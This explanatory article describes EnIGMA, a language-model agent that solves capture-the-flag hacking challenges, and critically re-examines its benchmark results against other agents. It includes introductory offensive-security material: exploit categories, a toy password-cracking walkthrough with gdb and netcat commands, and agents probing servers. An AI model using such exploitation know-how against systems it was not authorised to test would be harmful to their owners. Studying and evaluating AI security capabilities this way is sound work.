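# EnIGMA: a language-model agent for capture-the-flag security challenges

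## Security puzzles as tests for language models, 2023 to mid-2024

EnIGMA is a program that lets a large language model work on computer-security puzzles by itself. Talor Abramovich and fifteen co-authors published it in September 2024. The name stands for "Enhanced Interactive Generative Model Agent". They built it on SWE-agent, a Princeton University system in which a model fixes software bugs, and SWE-agent's project page lists EnIGMA as its mode for offensive security. EnIGMA added a way for the model to keep a debugger or a server connection open while it worked. By then, several groups had spent about a year testing language models on challenges from hacking competitions, and the models mostly failed.

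### Capture the flag

The puzzles come from capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs, which began at the DEFCON hacker conference in 1993 and have since become a standard part of security training. In the usual "jeopardy" format the organisers take a program, a file or a server, build a weakness into it, and hide a short string of text inside: the flag. A player who works out the weakness can reach the flag and hands it in for points. (There is also an attack-defence format, in which teams attack each other's systems while guarding their own. The tests for language models leave it aside.)

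*Language Agents as Hackers*, a 2023 workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, gives a very easy example. The player receives a file named "strings" and has to find the flag in it without running it. The file name hints at the Linux command `strings`, which prints the readable text in a file. The player applies this command to the file and finds the flag by filtering the output for "picoCTF", which begins every flag in that competition. Harder challenges follow the same course but take more work at each stage. According to *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the player recognises the type of weakness, builds an input that exploits it, sends the input, and watches how the target responds.

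Organisers usually sort challenges into six categories, which *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) describes. In cryptography challenges, the player gets an encrypted message, or access to a server that encrypts, and recovers the text by exploiting a flaw in the cipher or in how the organisers used it. Forensics challenges imitate a cybercrime investigation, with the flag hidden in, for example, a corrupted file or a recording of network traffic. In one, the player has to turn a file of seemingly random numbers back into a QR code.

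Binary exploitation challenges, which players call "pwn", start from a compiled program with a memory error. The classic example is the buffer overflow, where an input longer than the space reserved for it overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can craft the input to take over the program. Reverse engineering challenges also start from a compiled program, but the main work is finding out what it does, often with a decompiler, which translates machine code back into something close to source code. Web challenges present a site with a flaw such as SQL injection, where the site's database runs text typed into a form as a command. The miscellaneous category covers everything else, from Android apps to social engineering.

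*Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), from the UK's AI Safety Institute, explains that capture-the-flag challenges are useful for testing language models because each has a fixed flag, so a program can grade an answer by comparing two strings. No expert has to judge whether a description of a vulnerability is right or only sounds right. However, a near miss scores zero, and a model gets the same point for remembering a flag from its training data as for working it out. The institute wrote ten private challenges to rule out remembered flags.

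### A model in a loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to attempt a CTF. The scaffold is software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) presented an early general scaffold, which treats code as the model's action and the computer's output as its observation. The code runs inside a Docker container, an isolated environment that researchers can discard afterwards, which limits the damage if the model runs a command that wipes the file system.

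*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes the agent loop as three operations. At step *t*, the model reads its memory *m<sub>t</sub>* and produces a response *r<sub>t</sub>* that includes an action *a<sub>t</sub>*, in practice a shell command. The container executes the action, moves from state *s<sub>t−1</sub>* to *s<sub>t</sub>*, and returns an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*. The scaffold then builds the next memory *m<sub>t+1</sub>* from *m<sub>t</sub>*, *r<sub>t</sub>* and *o<sub>t</sub>*, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of steps. The memory need not include every earlier round, and the *Cybench* agent kept only the opening prompt and the last three rounds.

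Models do much better when they can see the results of their commands. On a set of database questions in *InterCode*, GPT-4 got 9.1% right when it had to write the query in one attempt and 73.7% when it could look at the output and try again, up to ten times. The loop stopped as soon as an answer was correct, which inflates the second figure somewhat. One of GPT-4's picoCTF runs shows how feedback helps. The task gave the address of a "flag printing service" that had started to glitch. GPT-4 connected with netcat, a command that opens a raw connection to a server, and got back the flag with its last characters written as Python character codes. It passed the text to Python, received an error because the container had no command named `python`, changed the command to `python3`, and got the flag.

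That service printed one line and closed the connection. But many CTF servers send a question and wait for a reply, and a debugger waits after every instruction. A scaffold that reads a command's output only after the command finishes can't easily work with such programs. EnIGMA's interactive agent tools are meant to fill this gap.

### Interfaces built for models

The other half of EnIGMA's ancestry is an idea about commands. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, kept the model fixed and asked which commands it should have. Programmers have code editors with search, navigation and error highlighting, while agents mostly got a bare Linux shell. People also skim past clutter easily. For a model, every line of output takes up room in a limited memory and can distract it. The paper's term for the commands a scaffold offers, together with the form in which results come back, is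 the agent-computer interface, and it sets out four rules for a good one:

- Commands should be simple, with few options and short documentation.
- One command should accomplish a meaningful step, so that the model does not have to string together many small ones.
- Feedback should be informative and brief. SWE-agent's file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time.
- Guardrails should catch errors early. The editor discards a change that breaks the syntax of the file and asks the model to try again.

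SWE-agent was tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in Python projects. With the full interface, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 18% of them, against 11% with a plain shell. The paper also reports a larger gain, 10.7 percentage points, but that compares SWE-agent with a shell agent that had no worked demonstration in its prompt. A search tool modelled on human editors, which steps through matches one at a time, lowered the score to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the agent reached with no special search tool. The model tended to go through every match until it had used up its budget. A tool that suits people can therefore be worse for a model than no tool, so it was at least plausible that debuggers, which were also designed for people, would need similar rework.

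### Four test sets and their first scores

The EnIGMA paper tests the agent on 390 challenges from four sets. The oldest set is InterCode-CTF, with 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. Two of its creators assembled it in six hours, solving each task themselves. It leans towards the basics, with 33 tasks on general skills, 27 on reverse engineering, 19 on cryptography and 15 on forensics. The other six cover binary exploitation and the web.

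GPT-4, with ten turns per task, solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Half of the 40 were general-skills tasks, and it solved none of the four in binary exploitation. Yang and colleagues report that all the successes came within the first four turns. If the first approach failed, the model mostly repeated it with small changes. In one run it read a password in plain view in a script, mistakenly submitted it as the flag, and then repeated the same few commands until its turns ran out.

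Google's models did no better. The *Gemini* (2023) report says they could solve various entry-level challenges but struggled with any that needed longer exploration and planning. In a later DeepMind evaluation, Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 InterCode-CTF tasks, according to *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). DeepMind left out some of the set's 100 tasks, which is common practice. The UK institute's software library runs 78 of them because the other 22 need internet access, according to Inspect Evals' *InterCode*. The scores of about 30% for Gemini and 40% for GPT-4 are therefore only roughly comparable.

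NYU CTF Bench is twice as large and much harder. Its 200 challenges come from the 2017 to 2023 rounds of CSAW, New York University's annual competition, and Shao and colleagues checked by hand that each one still works. Their agent could run commands, create files, call a decompiler, check a flag and give up. It had five attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. Even so, the percentages they report for each category work out to 8 solved challenges of 200 for Claude 3, 8 for GPT-3.5 and 10 for GPT-4. Mixtral and LLaMA solved none.

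The paper compares these results with those of human teams. Claude 3 looks surprisingly good in the 2022 final, with 1,500 points against the median team's 1,321. But a single challenge can be worth up to 500 points, so Claude 3 may have solved only three, and it scored nothing in either round of 2023. The breakdown of failures is probably more useful than this comparison. GPT-3.5 exceeded its limit on text length in a quarter of its failed attempts, and between 4% and 11% of the failures of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 happened because the model could not connect to the challenge.

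Cybench, from Stanford, followed in August 2024, a month before EnIGMA. It has 40 tasks from four recent professional-level competitions and measures difficulty by the time the first human team needed, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. One of the simpler tasks is a login page with a one-time password. The player gets a copy of the site's code, where one file contains the user name and password and another has a bug that lets a visitor skip the one-time code. The copy has only a dummy flag, so the agent has to carry out the attack over the network to get the real one from the server. In the first results from Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved 12.5%. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

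The fourth set has 50 challenges from HackTheBox, a company that hosts such puzzles for practice and ran one of the competitions Cybench draws its challenges from.

### Project Naptime and the question of who was first

In June 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities, published a system named Naptime. Its developers, Glazunov and Brand (2024), thought that existing tests, such as Meta's CyberSecEval 2, made models look weaker than they were. In that benchmark, the model received an entire C++ program and had to produce a single input that would break it, with no room for reasoning. Naptime gave the model room to reason, a code browser, Python, a debugger and up to 16 steps. The best score rose from 5% to 100% on Meta's buffer-overflow tests and from 24% to 76% on its "advanced memory corruption" tests.

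Those headline figures are the best of up to 20 tries, however, and the original scores came from one. The post also reports what GPT-4 Turbo did with Meta's plain prompt when it had the same number of tries:

| GPT-4 Turbo's score | Plain prompt, 1 try | Plain prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 2% | 20% | 71% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 32% | 42% | 36% | 76% |
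| The same, without an unintended easy crash | 26% | 32% | 32% | 55% |

(The plain-prompt figures for memory corruption come from programs that Google had rebuilt with AddressSanitizer, a checker that makes memory errors crash reliably. Without it, one try scored 16%.)

The gain on buffer overflows is very large however it is counted. On memory corruption, a single try with all of Naptime's tools beat a single try without them by only four points, and most of the rise to 76% came from repeated tries. The results also don't show how much the debugger contributed, because the model received it together with all the other tools. Glazunov and Brand were cautious about what the scores meant for real work, because these tests always contain a bug and the model always reaches it through the same kind of input, whereas much of a researcher's job is finding out where to look.

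Naptime gave a language model a debugger before EnIGMA did. Even earlier, the InterCode-CTF container came with GDB, the standard Linux debugger, and the NYU agent's container had debuggers too. In the log that Google published, Naptime's model specifies a file, a line and some expressions. The debugger tool starts the program from the beginning, stops at that line, reports the expressions' values, and lets the program run until it exits or crashes. To inspect the program again, the model has to start a new run. Naptime also had no counterpart to EnIGMA's server connection, because its targets took their input locally.

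Cybench comes closer, because Zhang and colleagues tried a variant of their agent that typed into a pseudoterminal, which preserves the terminal's state between commands. The version of the paper that reports this also tests o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, so it appeared no earlier than the month of EnIGMA's release. Turtayev and colleagues, who went on to argue that such tools were unnecessary, still credit EnIGMA with having "pioneered" them. That credit seems fair for sessions that stay open between turns while the model keeps its main shell, but too generous for debugging in general.

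## How EnIGMA works

EnIGMA came out in version 0.7.0 of SWE-agent (2024), whose release file is dated 24 September 2024. According to the release notes, five people joined the SWE-agent project to build it. Talor Abramovich, the first author, was at Tel Aviv University. Of the other fifteen authors, ten were at New York University or its Abu Dhabi campus, Ofir Press and three others were at Princeton, and John Yang, who had worked on both SWE-agent and InterCode, was at Stanford. NYU Tandon (2025), the university's engineering school, reports that the team presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver in 2025. The conference paper has a new title, *EnIGMA: Interactive Tools Substantially Assist LM Agents in Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. Yang and colleagues direct EnIGMA users to version 0.7 until it is updated for SWE-agent 1.0.

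### Programs that wait for input

A Linux shell reads a command, runs it, prints the result and waits for the next one. Programmers call this a read-evaluate-print loop, or REPL. A debugger has its own loop, so when someone types `gdb` into a shell, they get a new prompt, `(gdb)`, and everything they type goes to the debugger until they quit. Netcat does much the same with a remote server. A person who needs the shell in the meantime can open a second window. SWE-agent's *Interactive Agent Tools (IATs)* explains that earlier agents were built around a single running shell and could neither nest another loop inside it nor start one alongside it.

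Models sometimes issue commands that would only work without this limit. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system from New York University that had no interactive tools. In that system, Gemini 1.5 Flash started radare2, an interactive program for analysing compiled code, and then sent radare2's internal commands to the ordinary shell, which couldn't interpret them. The same sequence would work for a person because radare2 would still be open to receive the commands. GPT-4 Turbo made similar mistakes.

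EnIGMA's interactive agent tools are shell commands that control a second program running in the background. In the log in SWE-agent's *EnIGMA Tutorial*, for example, the model enters `debug_start`. The command prints a few gdb instructions between special markers and exits, so the main shell stays free while the debugger runs. The scaffold evidently picks out the marked lines, passes them to a separate gdb process, waits for the `(gdb)` prompt to reappear, and gives the output to the model.

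After every command, EnIGMA also shows the model which file is open, which directory it is in and which interactive session is running. The debugger and the server connection both write to the same field, which holds only one session name, so the design seems to assume one interactive session at a time alongside the main shell.

The scaffold also blocks `gdb`, text editors such as `vim`, and `python` or `bash` when run without a script. If the model tries one of these, an error message points it to the interactive commands.

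The documentation lists gdb, radare2, netcat, socat and metasploit, which people normally run as text in a terminal, and the difficulty it describes is that these tools wait for input. NYU Tandon instead describes the innovation as converting visual programs with clickable buttons into text that a model can process. That description fits Ghidra better than those tools, because people mostly use Ghidra, a decompiler, through windows and menus. EnIGMA provides access to it through two ordinary commands, `decompile` and `disassemble`, which print a function's code and finish.

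### Commands for the debugger and the server

The debugger tool has six commands. `debug_start` loads a program, with any arguments it needs, and halts it at its first instruction. `debug_add_breakpoint` sets the program to pause at a given function, memory address or line of source code. `debug_continue` runs the program to the next breakpoint, and `debug_step` advances it by a chosen number of machine instructions. `debug_exec` passes any other command to gdb, and `debug_stop` ends the session.

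The server connection tool has four commands. `connect_start` takes an address and a port. `connect_sendline` sends a line, either as text or as raw bytes written in hexadecimal. Raw bytes matter in binary exploitation because an input that overwrites a memory address often has to contain values that can't be typed on a keyboard. `connect_exec` passes other instructions to the connection program, and `connect_stop` closes the connection.

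Most of the debugger commands only rename something gdb can already do, so it isn't obvious that they should help. SWE-agent compares them to the buttons that graphical debuggers offer for frequent operations. The commands also include small safeguards. `debug_start` checks that the file exists and can run before it calls gdb, and it turns off gdb's confirmation prompts, which could otherwise leave the session waiting for an answer. The best evidence for such commands in 2024 came from Yang and colleagues' software-repair tests of SWE-agent, in which GPT-4 Turbo's score fell from 18.0% to 10.3% without the special command for editing files.

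On the other hand, a model's training data contains many examples of ordinary shell and gdb commands and probably none of `debug_step`. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, noticed their models calling tools by plausible names that didn't exist, such as `search_replace` when the tool was `replace_text`. They fixed this by making the wrong names work too.

Their main experiment gave an agent either a shell or a Python debugger and tested it on 500 software-repair tasks. GPT-OSS-120B scored 56.7% with the shell and 40.3% with the debugger, while Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 56.7% and 49.6%. When the agent had both tools, as in EnIGMA, the debugger brought no apparent benefit, though this last result may not apply to CTFs.

 

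The repair tasks come with source code, so a model can inspect a value by adding a print statement and rerunning the program. A CTF player often has only the compiled program, which makes this much harder, so a debugger is probably more useful there. The drop in scores without a shell does support keeping the main shell available in EnIGMA.

SWE-agent's developers have since moved towards plainer interfaces. They now work mostly on mini-swe-agent, which gives the model only a Bash shell, as *SWE-MILE* (2026) notes. Yang and colleagues report that it matches SWE-agent's performance, so the advantage of special commands may have depended partly on the models of 2024.

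### An invented example

The following toy challenge is an illustration, not a logged run. The player gets a small compiled program, `lock`, which takes a number as its password. A server runs the same check and hands out the flag to anyone who passes. The agent first enters `decompile ./lock` and learns that the program multiplies the password by 3, adds 5, and passes the result to a function named `check`, together with the value it expects. The program assembles the expected value from scrambled pieces while it runs, so the agent can't simply read it in the code. It continues as follows:

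| Command | Result |
|---|---|
| `debug_start ./lock 1` | The program loads with the guess 1 and halts at its first instruction |
| `debug_add_breakpoint check` | gdb will pause the program when it reaches `check` |
| `debug_continue` | The program runs and pauses there |
| `debug_exec 'info registers rdi rsi'` | The two values are 8 and 3710 |
| `echo $(( (3710 - 5) / 3 ))` | The main shell prints 1235 |
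| `debug_stop` | The debugger closes |
| `connect_start lock.example 4000` | The server asks for the password |
| `connect_sendline 1235` | The server replies with the flag |

The 8 comes from the guess (3 × 1 + 5), which confirms the formula, and 3710 is the required result. The agent does the arithmetic in the main shell while the program is still paused in the debugger, then hands in the flag with `submit`.

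An agent with a single shell would get stuck at the first row. It would type `gdb ./lock`, and gdb would print its prompt and wait for input while the scaffold waited for gdb to exit, until the command timed out. If the agent then typed `break check`, the shell would try to run it as a shell command, as it did with the radare2 commands.

But there is a way round. gdb has a batch mode, in which the agent lists all its instructions in advance:

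`gdb -batch -ex 'break check' -ex 'run 1' -ex 'info registers rdi rsi' ./lock`

This prints the same two values and exits. The agent can then send the password with `echo 1235 | nc -w5 lock.example 4000`, where `-w5` makes netcat quit after five idle seconds. For longer exchanges, it can write a Python script. EnIGMA's prompt recommends scripts for many jobs.

So the toy challenge doesn't strictly need interactive tools. They become more useful when the agent has to see one result before it can choose its next instruction, because in batch mode every new question requires another run from the beginning. They would also help if the server set a new puzzle for each connection. A script would have to contain a complete method for solving the puzzle, but an agent with an open connection could read it, work on it in the shell and then reply.

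Scripts can also fail. Udeshi and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a Python script to operate gdb, got errors because some utilities were missing, and couldn't fix the script after several attempts.

But a model with a debugger may not use it well. One real challenge in NYU CTF Bench, "gibberish_check", also asks the player to reverse-engineer a password checker. EnIGMA with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed it. According to Udeshi and colleagues, the agent began by submitting plausible-looking flags and never analysed the program in detail. Their system, which divides the work between several agents and has no interactive debugger, solved the challenge.

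### Keeping long outputs out of the way

Decompiling a large program can produce thousands of lines, and the model has to reread them at every later step unless the scaffold removes them. Extra text lowered the repair rate in SWE-agent's tests. The rate was 18.0% when the file viewer showed 100 lines at a time and the model saw only the last five outputs. Showing whole files lowered it to 12.7%, and showing the full history lowered it to 15.0%.

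EnIGMA adds a summarizer, and SWE-agent's *Summarizers Configuration* describes two forms of it. The simple form saves any output over a set number of lines to a file, without summarizing it, and directs the model to open the file in the viewer. In the tutorial's run the limit is 105 lines, presumably so that a full 100-line window from the viewer, plus its few extra lines of information, stays within the limit.

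The language-model summarizer makes a separate call to a model, by default the same one that runs the agent. The model receives some background on the challenge, the agent's latest command and the long output. It returns a short summary of what matters for the problem, and the agent sees this with a warning that the summary replaces a longer text.

The summary saves the agent from paging through a file, but it can leave out the one odd detail that reveals the flag. The summarizing model also has to read the whole output first. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Cyber-Zero* that decompiled code could be too long for some models to process, and chose the simple summarizer for EnIGMA+, their modified version.

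EnIGMA's file viewer shows files in pieces, which can matter as much as any security tool. Udeshi and colleagues compared logs for "collision_course", a cryptography challenge that EnIGMA solved with GPT-4o and their own system did not. Their agents kept printing large files in full and lost track of the task. EnIGMA used its viewer and editor to examine the files and then improve a brute-force script until it worked.

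### Prompts, development set and budget

The opening prompt describes the model as a skilled security professional and "top CTF player". It gives the flag format, lists the installed software and documents the special commands. A second message gives the challenge's name, category, points and files. The model must reply each time with one passage of reasoning and one command, then wait for the result.

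The prompt then gives some practical tips. The model should prefer existing tools to writing long programs, put Python code in a file, avoid printing binary data, and use a script if it has to try many possibilities. Two of the tips are a little confusing together, since one is to use the interactive tools and another is not to use interactive commands "AT ALL", except through the tools supplied. The prompt also invites the model to use any online resource. Players post solutions to past competitions on the web, so an agent could in principle look one up.

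EnIGMA's prompt can also include demonstrations, which are records of earlier runs that show the model how to work. Udeshi and colleagues, several of whom helped build EnIGMA, credit its results partly to learning from such examples. In SWE-agent, removing the demonstration lowered the repair rate from 18.0% to 16.3%. The tutorial's prompt template names each challenge's category, but its sample run includes no demonstrations. The tutorial also doesn't list which demonstrations the team used for each category in its tests.

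The team made a separate development set of 55 challenges in the same six categories as NYU CTF Bench. Using a separate set reduces the risk of tailoring the agent's tools and prompts to the test challenges, which would inflate its score. Udeshi and colleagues later used the same set to design their own system. They describe it as an extension of NYU CTF Bench, so it is probably closer in style to that benchmark than to the other three.

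Each attempt ends when the model submits a flag, gives up or reaches the spending limit, which is $3 per challenge by default. The tutorial's sample run uses a trivial challenge whose description contains the flag as "an example". GPT-4 still lists the files and checks the environment variables before it submits the flag on its third call. The run costs about 9 cents. Each call includes the conversation so far, so the scaffold sends the model 8,581 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word) and receives only 299. At 3 cents or more per call, $3 would pay for at most about a hundred calls, and fewer as the conversation grows.

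A dollar limit also gives cheap models more attempts at a problem than expensive models. Zhuo and colleagues considered this unfair when comparing models, so EnIGMA+ allows every model 40 turns instead.

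## What EnIGMA scored, and how much its tools explain

On the three harder test sets, EnIGMA did best with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. With this model, the agent solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, 20% of Cybench and 26% of the HackTheBox challenges. Udeshi and colleagues list these 2024 results alongside those for two OpenAI models. The table shows the share of challenges solved and, in brackets, the average cost of model calls per solved challenge.

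| Test set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF Bench | 13.5% ($0.35) | 9.5% ($0.62) | 7.0% ($0.79) |
| Cybench | 20.0% ($0.91) | 12.5% ($0.61) | 17.5% ($1.60) |
| HackTheBox | 26.0% ($0.53) | 16.3% ($1.71) | 18.4% ($1.35) |

On InterCode-CTF, the high-school set, EnIGMA solved 72 of 100 tasks, according to Turtayev and colleagues.

The reported costs look low because they leave out failed attempts. EnIGMA with Claude spent an average of $2.62 across all 200 NYU challenges, so a failed attempt cost about $2.97, almost the whole $3 budget. Including failed attempts, the 27 flags it found cost about $19 each. Successful attempts were usually much shorter, and in binary exploitation they cost 11 cents on average. EnIGMA mostly found the flag early or not at all, so a larger budget would probably have added few flags.

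Udeshi and colleagues also used EnIGMA's published transcripts to calculate its results by category. With Claude, it solved 18% of the binary exploitation challenges in NYU CTF Bench (7 of 39), 18% of those in reverse engineering, 20% in forensics, 17% in the miscellaneous category and 8% in cryptography. It solved none of the 19 web challenges, and none of its interactive tools was meant for websites. Ji and colleagues, whose own agent was also weak on web challenges, blame the need for graphical programs such as Burp Suite.

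### The 3.3-fold gain

SWE-agent's release notes advertise EnIGMA as "a 3.3x improvement over previous agents" on the NYU challenges. This figure matches comparing EnIGMA's 27 solved challenges with the 8 that Claude 3 solved using the older NYU agent. GPT-4 solved 10 with that agent, and the improvement over that result is 2.7x. The older agent also had five attempts at each challenge, so extra attempts are unlikely to explain EnIGMA's lead.

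But EnIGMA scored 27 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the older agent scored 8 with Claude 3, so the ratio reflects both a better agent and a better model.

A fairer test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component and run the same agent again. SWE-agent's documentation reports that an agent without the interactive tools does worse than EnIGMA, but gives no figure. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 2.1% from the interactive tools and 6.2% from demonstrations, but doesn't specify the model or the test set. If these are percentage points over all 390 challenges, the tools accounted for about 8 extra flags and the demonstrations about 24.

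These numbers are second-hand, and the survey isn't always accurate about EnIGMA. It describes the agent in one table as a "hierarchical multi-phase" pipeline, which doesn't match EnIGMA's design. If the numbers are right, the worked examples in the prompt helped about three times as much as the tools credited in the conference paper's title.

### The older agent with newer models

Udeshi and colleagues separated the agent from the model in another way. They reran the older NYU agent, which has no interactive tools, with newer versions of the models. The table converts their percentages into numbers of solved challenges. (EnIGMA's two GPT percentages on HackTheBox fit 8 and 9 solved out of 49 challenges, not 50.)

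| Model and agent | NYU CTF Bench (200) | Cybench (40) | HackTheBox (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, older agent | 26 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA | 27 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, older agent | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4o, EnIGMA | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, older agent | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, EnIGMA | 14 | 7 | 9 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older agent scored 13.0% on NYU CTF Bench, 15% on Cybench and 38% on HackTheBox. Its NYU score had more than tripled without any of EnIGMA's tools, and it solved 51 challenges across the three sets, slightly more than EnIGMA's 48. Most of the 3.3-fold gain therefore seems to come from the language model.

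However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to EnIGMA. Udeshi and colleagues used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, both released after EnIGMA. Part of the older agent's improvement may come from these newer models. They also don't report how many attempts the older agent had in the rerun, and its original score counted the best of five.

GPT-4 Turbo probably gives the fairest comparison, because the version in the rerun dates from April 2024, before EnIGMA's release. With this model, EnIGMA solved more challenges on all three sets, for a total of 30 against 22. With GPT-4o it solved 32 against 25, and that lead came entirely from NYU CTF Bench, where it scored 9.5% against 6.0%. So EnIGMA seems to have been a better agent for the GPT models, though by much less than a factor of three.

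Chance also matters for differences of this size. Udeshi and colleagues ran their own system, D-CIPHER, with GPT-4o at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. It solved 21 NYU challenges at a temperature of 1.0 and 18 at 0.95. They attribute the drop to the lower temperature, but such a small change should hardly matter, and it is at least as likely that scores vary by a few challenges from run to run.

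He and colleagues cite a more direct test by Erdem and colleagues, which repeated one attack scenario 100 times for each agent. The agents' success rates ranged from 25% to 85%, so any of them could have succeeded or failed on a single run. With this much variation, results of 27 and 26 amount to a tie. The gaps of 19 to 12 with GPT-4o and 13 to 19 with Claude on HackTheBox are harder to attribute to chance.

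The results by category suggest that the interactive tools may have helped mainly with binary exploitation, where players most often need both a debugger and a live server. With Claude on NYU CTF Bench, EnIGMA solved 7 binary exploitation challenges, compared with 3 for the older agent. In reverse engineering, the older agent led by 11 to 9. EnIGMA also did worse than the older agent on HackTheBox, which contains only cryptography and reverse engineering challenges.

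The GPT models don't show this pattern. EnIGMA's lead of seven challenges with GPT-4o was spread over five categories, and only one of the seven was in binary exploitation. Its lead of two with GPT-4 Turbo came entirely from forensics, where a debugger rarely helps much. The file viewer, summarizer or demonstrations are more likely explanations there.

Ji and colleagues provide some independent evidence that tools help. Their agent, CTFAgent, has commands to open a netcat session, send a line and close the session, much like EnIGMA's server connection. When they switched off the module that contains these commands, CTFAgent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 61 tasks instead of 73 on InterCode-CTF, and 8 instead of 18 on NYU CTF Bench.

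That is a large effect, but the module also included a better decompiler (IDA Pro) and hints that appeared when the model misused a tool. Of the ten challenges lost on the NYU set, one was in binary exploitation and the other nine were in reverse engineering, forensics, cryptography and the miscellaneous category. The decompiler and hints may therefore have mattered more than the open connection. CTFAgent also ran only once on each challenge.

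### Plain agents on InterCode-CTF

In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI-safety organisation, reported that an agent without interactive tools had solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. They barred it from using text editors and interactive programs to keep the design simple and reliable.

Their agent ran in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, with extra security programs and Python packages preinstalled. At each turn, GPT-4o wrote a thought and then issued a command. It received its whole history, with each output cut to 3,500 characters. Each attempt had 30 turns, and before turn 12 a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote a plan for the rest of the attempt. If an attempt failed, the agent started again from scratch, up to five attempts in all.

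With the original InterCode scaffold and one attempt, GPT-4o had solved 26 of the same 85 tasks. The improvement to 81 shows how much the software around a model can matter, even without a debugger. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that strong performance did not require interactive tools.

Comparing the plain agent's 95% with EnIGMA's 72% overstates the difference between them, because Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 of the 100 tasks on which EnIGMA was scored. Twelve needed internet resources that were no longer available, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched the website it came from. They also corrected the flag format of another task. Even if the plain agent had failed all 15, it would have solved 81 of the 100, still more than EnIGMA's 72. If EnIGMA also failed all 15, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%.

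The five attempts are a bigger problem for the comparison. When Turtayev and colleagues used the original scaffold, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised GPT-4 from 40 to 53 solved tasks and GPT-4o from 26 to 43. They don't give a single-attempt score for the final agent. An early version with 10 turns and no planning solved 83%, or about 71 tasks, but they don't say how many attempts it had.

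The paper's ablations show that the help from o1-preview mattered less. Each row of the table changes one feature of the final agent and keeps the five attempts.

| Change to the agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No plan | 78 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| Commands stop after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
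| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| InterCode's original way of reading commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 |

The agent lost eight tasks without "structured output", an OpenAI feature that makes the model's replies follow a fixed format. Only the switch to a smaller model hurt more. Reliable formatting therefore helped more than the planning, the longer attempts or the extra software. The gains from better planning were small, and a more elaborate method that explored several possible commands at each turn did no better than the final agent.

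The table has no row for a single attempt. It also has none for adding interactive tools, so it can't show whether a debugger would have helped. InterCode-CTF is poorly suited to testing this, because only one binary exploitation task was left after the exclusions. Turtayev and colleagues also report that their agent often needed only one or two turns, which leaves little use for a session that stays open. Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Their result is good evidence that a model can solve easy CTF tasks without interactive tools, but not much evidence about harder ones.

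### D-CIPHER's planner and executors

D-CIPHER, which Udeshi and colleagues published in February 2025, attempted the harder sets without interactive tools. It divides the work among several agents, each with its own conversation. An "auto-prompter" first explores the challenge for up to five rounds and writes a prompt. A planner reads this prompt, explores a little more, and assigns tasks one at a time. A new executor carries out each task and returns a summary.

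In the challenge that hides a QR code in a file of numbers, for example, the planner first had an executor examine the file. After receiving a summary, it delegated converting the file into an image and then reading the flag. The planner can run shell commands but can't create files or use the decompiler, which discourages it from doing everything itself. It sees only the summaries, so the long outputs stay in the executors' conversations. EnIGMA's summarizer has a similar purpose. The agents share a budget of $3 per challenge, the same as EnIGMA's default.

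With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench, 22.5% of Cybench and 44% of HackTheBox. Without the auto-prompter, its score rose to 22.0% on NYU CTF Bench but fell to 20.0% on Cybench. The 22.0% and 22.5% in the paper's abstract are the best results on each benchmark, but they come from different configurations.

The next table compares the agents on NYU CTF Bench, all with some version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

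| Agent | Solved (of 200) | Binary exploitation (of 39) | Cost per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older NYU agent, rerun | 26 | 3 | not reported |
| EnIGMA | 27 | 7 | $0.35 |
| D-CIPHER without planner | 28 | 3 | $0.36 |
| D-CIPHER | 38 | 5 | $0.52 |
| D-CIPHER without auto-prompter | 44 | 11 | $0.74 |

Without the planner, D-CIPHER is a single executor working from the auto-prompter's instructions, and it did about as well as EnIGMA. Adding the planner brought ten more flags, but only three more with GPT-4o, so a stronger model may be better at dividing up a problem.

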